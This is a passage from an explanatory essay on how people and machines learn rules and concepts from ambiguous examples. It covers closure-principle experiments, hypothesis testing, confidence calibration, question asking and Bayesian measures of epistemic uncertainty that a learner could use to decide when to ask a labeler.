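However, an initial preference for the inclusive rule can't be the whole explanation. A learner would have to start out favoring that rule by about 240 to 1 to reach 28% in the first row of the table, but by only a little over 2 to 1 to reach 48% in the third. The adults reacted to group size much less strongly than any learner that treats the four violations as random draws from the rule. The mixed sampling assumption that Navarro and colleagues proposed comes closer to the adults' responses. With no initial preference and θ = 0.065,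 which treats the violations as almost entirely weakly sampled, the model gives 28%, 44% and 48% for the first three rows. It still gives 50% for the last row, so it doesn't explain why the adults leaned toward inclusive rules when there was only one group on the island.

These percentages don't show how torn each person felt, because participants had to choose between "against the rule" and "not against the rule" and couldn't answer that they were unsure. Participants also rated their confidence that they knew the rule on a scale from 1 to 7. Adults averaged 4.4 in the 20% version and 5.1 in the 100% version. In the 80% version, they split almost evenly over the other group, yet their average confidence was 4.7, somewhat above the middle of the scale. Children averaged 5.4, and their confidence had almost no relation to age, although younger and older children often drew different conclusions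 from the same video.

### The rules of mice

A learner also needs a way to handle acts that no rule mentions. Philosophers and lawyers have two standard defaults for this, known as closure principles. The natural liberty principle permits whatever the rules do not forbid, while the residual prohibition principle forbids whatever the rules do not permit.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people use both, depending on how the rules are worded. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated their experiment with 80 adults and extended it. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules. Half the participants read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone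 then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). Neither pair of rules logically implies anything about the green barn.

The average rating was 1.93 among people who read the permissions and 5.74 among those who read the prohibitions. Stegall and colleagues gave 40 more adults a third version, in which mice must visit the red and yellow barns, and tried simpler wording on 103 children aged four to six.

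| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' rating of the green barn as permissible (1–6) | Adults' rating of it as forbidden (1–6) | Children who said the green barn was okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 10 of 33 |

Nichols and Gaus explain the first two rows by the assumption that a helpful teacher chose the rules. A teacher listing the open barns would have included the green one if it were open, and a teacher listing the closed barns would have included it if it were closed.

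The inference depends on the list being complete. In the story it almost certainly is, because the book has only two rules, but we can seldom assume this of a training set. Someone who labels a hundred outcomes, whether all "good" or all "bad", hasn't implied that the unlabeled ones are the opposite. Two labelers with the same values could produce these two training sets, yet a machine that copied the human defaults would learn to forbid new acts from the "good" set and permit them from the "bad" set. In the happy-human example, a list of prohibitions written by someone who never thought of animatronic figures would leave the system free to build them.

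People fill the gap with a default, whereas a cautious learner might ask. Participants could have marked the middle of the scale to show they were unsure about the green barn, but their average ratings were close to the ends. Defaults are practical, because a mouse that knew neither closure principle would have to ask about every barn it came to. But a default is safe only if the person who made the list had considered the kind of act in question.

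The third row shows a case in which the default itself is ambiguous. Adults were divided over whether Marky may visit the green barn. Their average answer of 4.02 leaned slightly towards agreement that he may, but wasn't reliably different from the midpoint of 3.5. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was 2.27. That is close to the largest possible value for that average on a six-point scale, so most people must have answered near one end or the other. Some evidently took "must visit the red and yellow barns" to leave mice free to go elsewhere once they had done so, while others took it to confine them to those barns.

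Children leaned the other way from the average adult in this version, with 23 of 33 answering that the green barn was not okay. The sample is small, and Stegall and colleagues had not yet tested all 120 children they planned to. They suggest that young children may be strict about norms in general or may confuse what people ought to do with what they can do. They also suspect that the adult default is partly cultural, since the participants came from a society that highly values personal choice. People in societies with stricter norms might infer from the obligations that everything else is forbidden. If so, an engineer who wants a machine to share human defaults would have to decide whose defaults to use.

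### Rival explanations

Many psychologists use emotion to explain the distinctions people draw between moral cases. Most people think it is permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of the train to save five. On this account, people object to the push because the thought of it is upsetting. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, wrote versions of these dilemmas with as little emotional force as possible and found a similar difference in people's judgments. So strong emotion isn't necessary for the distinction, although it may strengthen people's reactions in the original cases.

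On another account, people are born with a moral grammar, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds that they are born with a grammar for language. Its best-known defender, the legal scholar John Mikhail, argues that children arrive at fine moral distinctions nobody has taught them. He includes the natural liberty principle in this innate grammar. Nichols answers in his 2021 book *Rational rules* that children do have enough evidence if they use it statistically. He offers accounts of how they could learn act-based rules, the expectation of further act-based rules, and the principle of liberty. May reports that a collection of recorded conversations with children supports one part of this, since adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

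The experiments don't show whether people's expectation of act-based rules is learned or innate. Ayars and Nichols showed that a few examples can shift the expectation, so it isn't fixed, but it could still be innate and adjustable. They conclude only that people might have learned it. The difference matters to engineers because if people learn the expectation from ordinary evidence, a machine could learn it too, whereas designers would have to discover an innate grammar and build it in. May adds that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules from the evidence children get, this would count against Nichols's view.

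A third account covers only parochial rules. Some psychologists think that merely noticing a social group leads people to treat its habits as binding on its members and no one else. In experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Partington and colleagues designed their island to test this account. The same share of each group wore ribbons in every version, so a bias based on the groups' habits would not change with group size, but the adults' answers changed with it. If the account were right, the youngest children should have been parochial, but they were the most inclusive. Partington and colleagues concede that a group bias could still operate when children hear a general statement about a group, such as "Hibbles eat red berries", instead of seeing labeled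 violations.

### When the narrow reading is wrong

People may well infer a narrow rule from a few violations, but that rule can still be the wrong one. May points out that much ordinary wrongdoing consists of failures to act and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning has to explain how people learn the common rules against these. Nichols accepts that people can learn wider rules if someone shows them violations of the wider kind. Nichols also defends act-based rules as easier to follow and enforce.

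May's other objection is that the evidence in Nichols's theory is mostly what parents and society call a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. A perfect statistical learner in a prejudiced society would learn its prejudices. Partington and colleagues regard this as a problem of "garbage in, garbage out" and recommend giving learners more inclusive evidence. May doubts that moral progress works this way. American attitudes toward gay people improved within a few decades across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so young people learning new rules from their parents can't account for much of the change. May thinks that when somebody they already loved and respected came out as gay, many people resolved the inconsistency by changing their general view of gay people, without anyone giving them a new set of labeled violations.

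People also learn from how their decisions turn out. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants. Participants faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which they could follow a moral rule or break it for the sake of a better result. After each choice they read what happened, but no one labeled the choice right or wrong. In the first experiment, when breaking the rule always turned out well, the share who chose to break it rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. When following the rule always turned out well, that share fell from 56% to 44%. Evidence about outcomes could help a learner choose between an act-based and a consequence-based rule when the labels fit both.

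*Learning social rules* accepts that a narrow inference makes perfect sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws. A moral rule is different because it has a purpose, and people can ask what it is and extend the rule to whatever else would serve it. A law with a loophole forbids too little to achieve its aim, so legislators close the loophole. A law that lets men vote but not women fits no reasonable account of what voting rights are for, yet somebody could learn that law correctly from examples alone without ever asking whether it should cover more people. *Resource-rational contractualism* offers a related account, in which people use moral rules as shortcuts to arrangements that would benefit everyone involved, and create, adjust or override the rules when a new case calls for it.

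Knowing a rule's purpose would help a learner decide how far to extend the rule, but the learner has to infer the purpose too. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a summer camp that bans "cannonballing" into the pool. In some versions, the camp bans it because the splashes ruin children's pictures in a nearby art tent, and in others because the noise distracts the young artists. The researchers wrote 28 scenarios that vary the purpose and the circumstances, and put them to 149 people. On a day with no art class, neither purpose is a reason to forbid a cannonball. On a day when the children are already making a lot of noise by popping paint balloons to make pictures, one more splash will hardly distract them but could still ruin their work. A learner who knows only that the camp bans cannonballs can't tell whether the ban still serves its purpose that day, because both purposes fit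 the rule equally well.

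## Do people notice when examples fit more than one concept?

The Bayesian models of word and rule learning predict which concept people will settle on, but people could settle on it without ever considering another. Only someone who had considered several concepts would know when to ask which one is meant. To find out whether people notice a rival concept, researchers have studied what people explore, test and ask, and how certain they feel, with mixed results.

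### Toys with two possible causes

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from preschoolers. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, gave 64 children aged four and five a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop out of the top, and the other a straw puppet. With 16 of the children, the experimenter and the child pressed both levers at the same moment, three times, and the duck and the puppet appeared together each time. This evidence was confounded, meaning that the possible causes always occurred together, so either lever might have worked the duck, the puppet or both. The other 48 children, in three groups, also saw what each lever did by itself.

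The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the child alone with both boxes for a minute. Children usually prefer a new toy. Two of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately spent longer on the yellow box, and the third divided its time about evenly. The children who had seen only confounded evidence spent longer on the old red box. While playing with it, 12 of the 16 pressed each lever separately, which would show them what each one does.

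These children seem to have responded to a gap in the evidence itself. They were not reacting to a failed prediction, because the duck and the puppet had appeared every time, so a child who expected them to appear again would always have been right.

They may still have separated the levers by luck, since a child who plays with a box long enough will probably press one lever alone. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, therefore tested whether preschoolers specifically choose informative actions. An experimenter placed four plastic beads, one at a time, on a machine that could light up and play music. For some children all four beads set it off, and for others only two did. The children then saw two new pairs of beads, one that snapped apart and one that was stuck together, and both pairs set off the machine. Children who had seen every bead work could assume that all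 the new ones worked too, but children who had seen only half of them work couldn't tell which bead in a pair was responsible.

Cook and colleagues measure the value of an action by its expected information gain, the average amount by which its result would reduce the learner's uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to go either way yields 1 bit. Suppose each bead has a 50% chance of working and a pair has set off the machine. Three equally likely possibilities remain: only the left bead works, only the right one does, or both do. Trying one bead alone then yields an expected 0.92 bits, while trying the pair together again yields nothing. If 95% of beads work, trying one alone yields only 0.28 bits.

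The children's play followed this pattern. The table shows how many tested both beads of a pair separately during a minute of free play.

| Beads available | All four earlier beads had worked | Two of the four had worked |
|---|---|---|
| A pair that snaps apart, and a stuck pair | 1 of 20 | 19 of 40 |
| Only the stuck pair | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

In the second row, the children had to invent the test. They stood the stuck pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, then turned it over. The researchers hadn't initially thought of this themselves. Children with ambiguous evidence didn't try a wider variety of actions in general, so they weren't just playing more adventurously.

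However, about half of the children with ambiguous evidence never carried out the full test, even though the possible causes were in plain view. A child can see two levers or two beads, but nobody looking at the tank photographs has a reason to consider the weather as a second possible explanation. Cook and colleagues expect children to do worse with more variables, and they don't claim that preschoolers explicitly understand experimental design. Baer and Kidd, in *Learning with certainty in childhood*, argue that uncertainty can prompt even infants and nonhuman animals to seek information, though they can't report being uncertain.

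Children can also resolve uncertainty by asking someone. In *Learning Who Knows What* (Mills and Landrum, 2016), 188 four- and five-year-olds questioned two puppets, only one of which gave reliable answers, to work out which of four pictures was in a box. Some children had only watched the puppets answer sample questions, while the experimenter had told others which puppet knew a lot. Those who had only watched were less certain which puppet was more helpful and asked more questions that double-checked an answer, but they identified the pictures as accurately as the others. In earlier work that Mills and Landrum describe, children asked the knowledgeable puppet more questions when the other one admitted ignorance than when it confidently gave wrong answers.

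Mills and Landrum divide asking into four steps: recognizing that one needs help, choosing whom to ask, deciding what to ask, and deciding how much to ask. Their experimenters handled the first step for the children by telling them that the picture was hidden and that the puppets could help. A learner with an ambiguous value concept has to recognize the need for help without a prompt.

### Testing only the favored rule

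Adults often fail to look for a second concept when nothing prompts them to. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

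Six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up by two, and one never announced a rule.

| | First announcement right (6 students) | First announcement wrong (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sets tried beforehand | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Ratio of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons to sets that fitted them | 1.79 | 0.24 |
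| Share of sets that did not fit Wason's rule | 21% | 4% |

Of the 22 students who were wrong, 15 hadn't tried any set that conflicted with their own reasons. One of the 22 tried 1, 3, 5; then 16, 18, 20; then 99, 101, 103. All three sets fitted the rule, and she announced that the rule was adding two, because the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". After Wason rejected this, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two. He rejected that too, and she proposed that the two gaps are equal, which is equivalent for all the sets she had tried. She gave up after 45 minutes.

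Her three tests ruled out some possibilities, such as "multiples of the first number", but they couldn't help her choose between "add two" and "any increasing numbers". She picked the sets herself, which made this weak sampling, and both rules predicted a "yes" every time, so a Bayesian learner would have been exactly as undecided between them after the tests as before. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 wouldn't have helped either, since both rules exclude that set. She needed to try a set that her own rule excluded and hear "yes", as she would have with 1, 2, 3.

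Her first guess was reasonable. A helpful teacher with "any increasing numbers" in mind would hardly choose 2, 4, 6 as an example, and Wason suggests that students used to number-series puzzles may have expected only one answer. After Wason rejected their first rule, 10 of the 22 students got the right one at their next attempt. But they needed someone to tell them they were wrong, and Wason notes that in real life there is usually no such authority.

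Psychologists often cite results like these as evidence of a "confirmation bias". In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that many of these results are better explained by a positive test strategy, in which people test cases that their hypothesis covers. This isn't the same as avoiding evidence against the hypothesis. Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the right concept.

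| The learner's hypothesis is | Example | Can testing a case it covers expose the mistake? | Can testing a case it excludes do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | "add two", when the rule is "any increasing numbers" | no | yes |
| too broad | "even numbers", when the rule is "powers of 2" | yes | no |
| partly overlapping | "is bright", when the concept is "contains a tank" | yes | yes |

Wason's task belongs in the first row, where the strategy can't work. But when a hypothesis partly overlaps a rare concept, positive tests are usually more efficient. Suppose the right concept and the hypothesis each cover 10 cases out of 100 but share only 5. A randomly chosen case inside the hypothesis has a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, while one outside it has less than a 6% chance.

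So the strategy is sensible for someone looking for a rare property with a hypothesis of about the right size, but poor for a learner that has just applied the size principle, which favors the narrowest plausible hypothesis. A learner that has settled on "contains a tank and is bright" will ask only about bright examples with tanks. The labeler will confirm each one, and the learner will never find out whether tanks under cloud also count.

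### What certainty follows

Someone who tests only one concept could still feel less certain than someone whose evidence rules out the alternatives. *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018) compared people's certainty with the certainty their evidence justified. In the first experiment, 552 people learned an invented word, "daxxy". They saw 24 pictures of shapes that varied in color, size and form, and guessed whether each one was daxxy. After each guess they learned the right answer and reported whether they were certain what the word meant. The rule varied between participants, from "red" to combinations of all three features.

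Martí and colleagues also built an ideal learner, a Bayesian model with an infinite space of logical rules, and gave it the same evidence as the participants. At every step they could calculate the model's uncertainty about which rule was right, its uncertainty about which objects were daxxy, and the probability of its best rule. They then tested whether these quantities or the participants' own record of right and wrong answers better predicted how certain participants said they were.

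The ideal learner predicted people's answers fairly well, accounting for half the variation in average accuracy, but it predicted their certainty less well. The best single predictor of certainty was the number of right answers in the last five trials. The next table shows how strongly each of six quantities predicted certainty when the researchers put them on a common scale and analyzed them together.

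| Quantity | Weight in predicting certainty |
|---|---|
| Right answers in the last five trials | 0.69 |
| Number of trials so far (logarithm) | −0.60 |
| Right answers in total | 0.54 |
| Ideal learner's uncertainty about which objects are daxxy | −0.34 |
| Ideal learner's uncertainty about which rule is right | −0.10 |
| How well the best rule fits the evidence (logarithm) | −0.04 |

The weight for the number of trials is negative because, for a given number of right answers, more trials mean a worse record. The last two weights were not reliably different from zero. Martí told ZME Science that people could get their first 19 guesses wrong and still feel very confident if they got the last five right.

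The paper's title overstates the case a little. People's certainty did partly follow the ideal learner's uncertainty about the objects, which is the kind that matters for detecting ambiguity. If two rules gave the same answer for every object, people had no practical reason to feel unsure between them. When the researchers compared averages across participants, uncertainty about the objects predicted certainty even better than recent success did. Recent success was the better predictor once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between concepts. Martí and colleagues also concede that recent success has an advantage as a predictor, because a person's own record reflects lapses of attention that a model of the evidence can't capture.

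In a second experiment, 577 people saw all eight labeled objects at once and received no feedback. The number of objects they labeled correctly was again the best predictor of certainty. But they reported their certainty before labeling any objects, so they couldn't have based it on that score. The result may just mean that people had some sense of how much they had learned. In a third experiment, 536 people answered the question "Are you certain you're right?" after each guess, and recent success again best predicted their certainty.

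In *Emergence of certainty representations for guiding concept learning*, Yang, Marti and colleagues (2024) gave children a similar task. The ideal-learner model could account for younger children's certainty, while older children's certainty mainly followed how well they had seen themselves do. This fits with preschoolers' interest in a box that had always worked as they expected, but the tasks differ too much to show that people become less sensitive to ambiguity as they grow up.

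The wording of the question also affects how closely people's judgments match their learning. In *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments*, Žauhar, Bajšanski and Domijan (2016) had students repeatedly sort eight shapes into two categories until they mastered the rule or completed 20 rounds. One group of 43 rated their confidence in each answer, while another 35 students rated once per round how close they felt to finding the rule.

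| Rule | Accuracy | Confidence in each answer | Correlation of accuracy with confidence | Correlation of accuracy with feeling close to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color alone | 97% | 97% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A combination of color and shape | 82% | 86% | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Color, with exceptions | 75% | 82% | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The accuracy and confidence figures come from the group that rated each answer. These students were overconfident on the two harder rules. Judgments about the rule as a whole matched accuracy more closely, and the difference between the correlations was statistically reliable for the harder rules. Žauhar and colleagues suggest this may be because students rated their closeness to the rule just after receiving feedback on all eight shapes, which gave them a good summary of their recent results. These judgments, too, may therefore have depended on past success.

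Misplaced certainty also affects whether people look for more evidence. In *Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning* (2025), participants could pay a fee for further feedback, and their choices depended on how confident they were, not how accurate. Modeling suggested that highly confident participants processed feedback less because they expected to learn less from it. This is efficient when confidence is justified, but people who are confidently wrong will turn down evidence that could correct them.

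### How good people's questions are

Even someone who knows they are uncertain has to think of a useful question. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) studied this with a version of the game Battleship. Three ships, each two to four tiles long, lie hidden on a six-by-six grid, which allows about 1.6 million arrangements. The researchers showed 40 people 18 partly uncovered boards and let them ask one question about each in ordinary English. They then translated 605 of the questions into small computer programs to calculate each one's expected information gain.

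People asked sensible and varied questions. Only 13% were about the color of a single tile, and these gave 0.75 bits of information on average. The rest, such as "How many tiles is the blue ship?" or "Do the red and purple ships touch?", averaged 1.26 bits. People also adapted their questions to the board, since the same questions were less informative when the researchers randomly reassigned them to other boards. But people rarely thought of the best questions. The correlation between how often they asked a question and how informative it was averaged only 0.16. Few asked for the location of one tile of a particular ship, though this was often among the most informative questions.

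People had difficulty inventing questions, but not judging them. When 45 other people ranked six ready-made questions for each board, the correlation between their rankings and the questions' information gain averaged 0.89. Another 41 people, who received an answer to their top-ranked question and could earn money by using it, did about as well.

Battleship is a favorable setting because players know every possible kind of arrangement and can see which tiles are still covered. Someone with an ambiguous concept may not know the alternatives. Still, people's skill at recognizing a good question suggests a division of labor in which a machine produces many candidate questions and then scores them. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2026) applies this approach to language models in a two-player version of the game. Many of the models struggled to ask informative questions compared with 42 human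 players. Adding Bayesian calculations raised the expected information gain of the models' questions by up to 0.227 bits.

### What a machine should copy

Recent success was a fairly good guide to whether Martí's participants had the right rule, because they saw every possible object during the experiment and a wrong rule would eventually give a wrong answer. The tank photographs can't expose a wrong rule this way, because "is bright" and "contains a tank" both give the right answer for all of them. If a machine's confidence follows its past success, it will be fully confident even though the two concepts are completely confounded. A person who supervises the machine by watching its results is likely to become confident for the same reason.

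The preschoolers' behavior is a better model. They returned to the red box because its levers had never moved separately, even though the box had always worked. A machine could similarly track which features have always occurred together in its labeled examples, and treat each such pair as an open question no matter how well it performs.

A machine could also use a test that Wason describes in discussing his results, which doesn't require a rival hypothesis. The learner takes a case that the labeler has accepted and changes it just enough that the learner's rule excludes it. For example, a classifier that has learned "is bright" would darken a photograph of a tank and leave everything else alone. The labeler would still answer "tank", which would reveal the classifier's mistake even if it had no concept of tanks. The learner that Yudkowsky described, which queried random pixels of middling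 brightness, went wrong because it kept nothing from the original photographs except their brightness.

But this test works only if the learner's rule excludes something that the right concept includes. The rule "human-shaped things proclaiming happiness" instead includes things that the right concept excludes. If the learner changes a happy person so that the rule no longer applies, the labeler will probably give the result a lower rating, and the learner will have no reason to reject the rule. To expose the mistake, the learner has to change something that the rule ignores, for example by replacing the person with a human-shaped machine. The rule ignores the wind too, so the learner still has to rank the neglected dimensions.

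## How can a learner measure how undecided its concept is?

Suppose a labeler gives a learner ten examples of good outcomes, such as a farmer recovering from an illness, a student finishing a degree, and a family moving into a warm house. All of the people in the examples live in the same country. The labeler may have meant that only people in this country count, or that all people do. Both hypotheses fit the ten labels, but they differ on whether most of the people on Earth count.

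Suppose there are 100 kinds of case in which somebody's life goes well, and 40 of them involve people in the home country. The narrow hypothesis ("its people count") covers those 40, and the broad one ("all people count") covers all 100. The learner initially considers both equally plausible. If it could measure how undecided it is, it could use the result to decide when to ask. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and some of them give opposite results for this example.

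### Four measures of doubt

The simplest measure uses the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that fit every label so far:

V = all h for which h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i

The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes version space learning, in which the learner discards a hypothesis as soon as it gets one label wrong and treats all the others as possible, without ranking them. The learner's doubt is log₂|V|, where V is the set of remaining hypotheses. With two hypotheses left, the doubt is 1 bit, and more examples from the home country will never lower it. The method depends on perfect labels, since one wrong label could permanently eliminate the right hypothesis.

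A learner that keeps probabilities can use the entropy of its posterior instead:

H[h | D] = −Σ p(h | D) log₂ p(h | D)

D stands for the labeled examples, and the sum runs over the hypotheses. With two hypotheses, the entropy is 1 bit when they are equally probable, 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0 when the learner is certain.

Both numbers describe the learner as a whole, so they don't show which cases are in doubt. They can also be high when no case is in doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the entropy of a model's parameters needn't match the uncertainty in its predictions, because different parameters can produce the same predictions.

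To check whether a new case x is undecided, the learner can compare the surviving hypotheses' verdicts on it. They all call a recovery at home "good", but they disagree about a recovery abroad. If the hypotheses have probabilities, the learner can take the weighted average of their predictions and calculate its entropy, H[y | x, D], where y is the verdict on x.

The last measure is the information that a label would carry about the hypothesis:

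I(y; h | x, D) = H[y | x, D] − E_h H[y | x, h]

The term H[y | x, D] is the total uncertainty about the verdict. E_h H[y | x, h] is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses weighted by their posterior probabilities. Subtracting this label noise from the total leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this formula to choose queries in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Machine learning researchers often call the label noise aleatoric uncertainty and the difference epistemic uncertainty.

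### Two cases at 50%

Suppose the learner is evenly split between the narrow and the broad hypothesis. It considers a nurse abroad who recovers from an illness, and a violinist at home who gives up music for a well-paid job. Only the broad hypothesis counts the nurse's recovery as good. The hypotheses agree about the violinist, who lives in the home country, but the labeler could label that case either way. The learner predicts "good" with 50% probability in both cases.

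| Case | Chance of "good" | Total uncertainty (bits) | Label noise (bits) | Information about the hypothesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery at home | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery abroad | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Violinist at home | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery abroad, if the labeler slips 10% of the time | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The other measures don't distinguish the nurse case from the violinist case. The version space and the posterior entropy are the same for both cases. Both verdicts are possible in each, and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in each. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* makes the same point with coins. After averaging, the chance of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin the learner knows nothing about. To see the difference, the learner has to look at what each hypothesis predicts before averaging.

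MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a cruder test, in which a learner treats a case as ambiguous if the hypotheses that have done well so far give it probabilities that differ by more than a set amount. This test also separates our two cases, because the two hypotheses give the nurse's recovery probabilities of 0 and 1 but both give the violinist 0.5. However, it counts a barely plausible remaining hypothesis as much as a likely one, while the information measure weights each by its posterior probability.

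A learner that ignores the distinction wastes questions. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations that learners keep returning to noisy regions when they query wherever total uncertainty is highest. Such a learner could ask about one violinist after another, get an essentially random answer each time, and never find out who counts.

Houlsby and colleagues also show that the information measure equals the expected drop in posterior entropy from a label. In the last row of the table, for example, if a labeler who slips 10% of the time calls the recovery abroad "good", the posterior probability of the broad hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, and the entropy falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47. To calculate the expected drop directly, the learner would have to update its posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. The formula uses only the current posterior, so it is practical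 for large models.

The formula also works when a human expert gives the answers. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies it to questions about what causes what. The method favors pairs of variables for which the candidate causal diagrams confidently predict conflicting answers from the expert, and it subtracts the noise in the expert's answers.

### Confidence that the examples don't justify

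All of these calculations except the version space start from a posterior, which depends on how the learner thinks the labeler chose the examples. Under weak sampling, examples from the home country leave the odds even, so asking about a recovery abroad always yields 1 bit. Under strong sampling, each example favors the narrow hypothesis by 100/40, or 2.5 to 1. The probability of the narrow hypothesis rises to 0.94 after three examples and about 0.9999 after ten. After ten examples, asking about a recovery abroad yields 0.0015 bits on average, so the learner has almost no reason to ask.

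This confidence is reasonable if the labeler drew the examples at random from the concept. Someone who thinks all people count would then produce ten home examples in a row only once in about 9,500 tries. But if the labeler took the examples from a local newspaper, the run of home examples has nothing to do with who counts, and the size principle makes the learner more confident than it should be. The version space avoids this mistake because it contains every concept that fits the examples, however unlikely the examples would be under that concept. For the same reason, it contains "everyone except people named Olga" until an Olga appears in the examples.

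The learner usually can't observe how the labeler chose the examples. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* points out that a learner has to infer both the extent of the concept and the process that produced the sample. People aren't a dependable model for doing this. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when they knew that sampling was strong, but still not consistently.

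A learner can assign probabilities to possible sampling processes, just as it does to possible concepts. How much this helps depends on which processes it considers. The table shows the probability of the narrow hypothesis under several assumptions.

| How the learner thinks the examples arose | After 3 examples | After 10 | Value of asking about a recovery abroad, after 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
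| Certainly drawn from the concept | 0.94 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 |
| 50% chance: from the concept; 50%: from all 100 kinds of case | 0.89 | 0.9998 | 0.003 |
| Each example has a 10% chance of coming from the concept, otherwise from all 100 kinds | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% chance: from the concept; 10%: only from cases at home | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 50% chance: from the concept; 50%: only from cases at home | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
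| Certainly picked regardless of the concept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the second row, the learner assigns a 50% probability to the labeler having picked cases regardless of the concept, yet it is nearly as confident as in the first row. Ten cases all from the home country would be unlikely if the labeler had picked from the whole world, so the learner infers that they came from a concept that covers only the home country.

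The third row uses the mixed sampling assumption that Navarro and colleagues proposed. The learner becomes confident more slowly, but enough examples would still bring it as close to certainty as you like.

The fourth and fifth rows include the true explanation, which is that the labeler saw only cases from home. Let c be the probability that the learner gives this explanation at the start. Under the narrow hypothesis, each example has a chance of 1/40 whichever way the labeler chose it. Under the broad hypothesis, the chance is 1/100 if the examples came from the concept, but 1/40 if the labeler saw only home cases. After n examples, Bayes' rule gives

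p(narrow | D) = 1 / (1 + c + (1 − c) × 0.4ⁿ)

The last term shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate, so the probability can never rise above 1/(1 + c). If c is 1%, the learner will never be more than about 99% sure that only its compatriots count, even after a million examples. A small suspicion that the labeler might see only part of the world protects the learner better than a large suspicion about the wrong thing. But somebody has to give the learner that idea.

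### When more data doesn't help

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that goes away with enough data, and measure it with the information formula. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. The proof uses a problem with two regions, where all the training data come from one region. A hidden coin toss determines the labels in the other region but doesn't affect those in the training region. The information measure gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about the other region, and no amount of training data lowers it, although a single label from the other region would remove it.

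The one-country example has the same structure if sampling is weak. The learner could study a million home cases without getting any closer to knowing whether people abroad count, and then find out from a single label from abroad. Even if one labeled case in a thousand came from abroad, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the first hundred did. Young shows more generally that n labels do almost nothing to settle such a question unless the share from the other region is at least about 1/n.

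More examples like those the learner already has can even increase its uncertainty about other cases. In another of Young's constructions, the uncertainty about a point outside the training region rose by about a quarter as the number of examples went from 2 to 32.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into label noise, doubt that more of the same data would remove, and doubt that only a different kind of data would remove. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty combines the last two, so an engineer who sees it stay high might collect more of the same data when only a different kind would help. Ordinary calibration tests, which check whether outcomes given a 50% chance happen half the time, don't reveal the problem. Young also shows that disagreement among several trained networks, a common stand-in for the information measure, can vanish while the real uncertainty stays the same.

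### Asking twice

The learner uses its own hypotheses to split its uncertainty into noise and ignorance, so it would be useful to check the split against real labels. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) argues that one label per case isn't enough for this check, because the variation in single labels reflects only the total uncertainty. It proposes training a model to predict pairs of labels for the same case.

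In the one-country example, suppose two labelers share the same concept and judge each case independently. They always agree about the nurse abroad, whether or not they think the recovery counts, but they agree about the violinist only half the time. A model that predicts pairs of labels well must therefore treat the two cases differently, even though it gives each single label a 50% chance.

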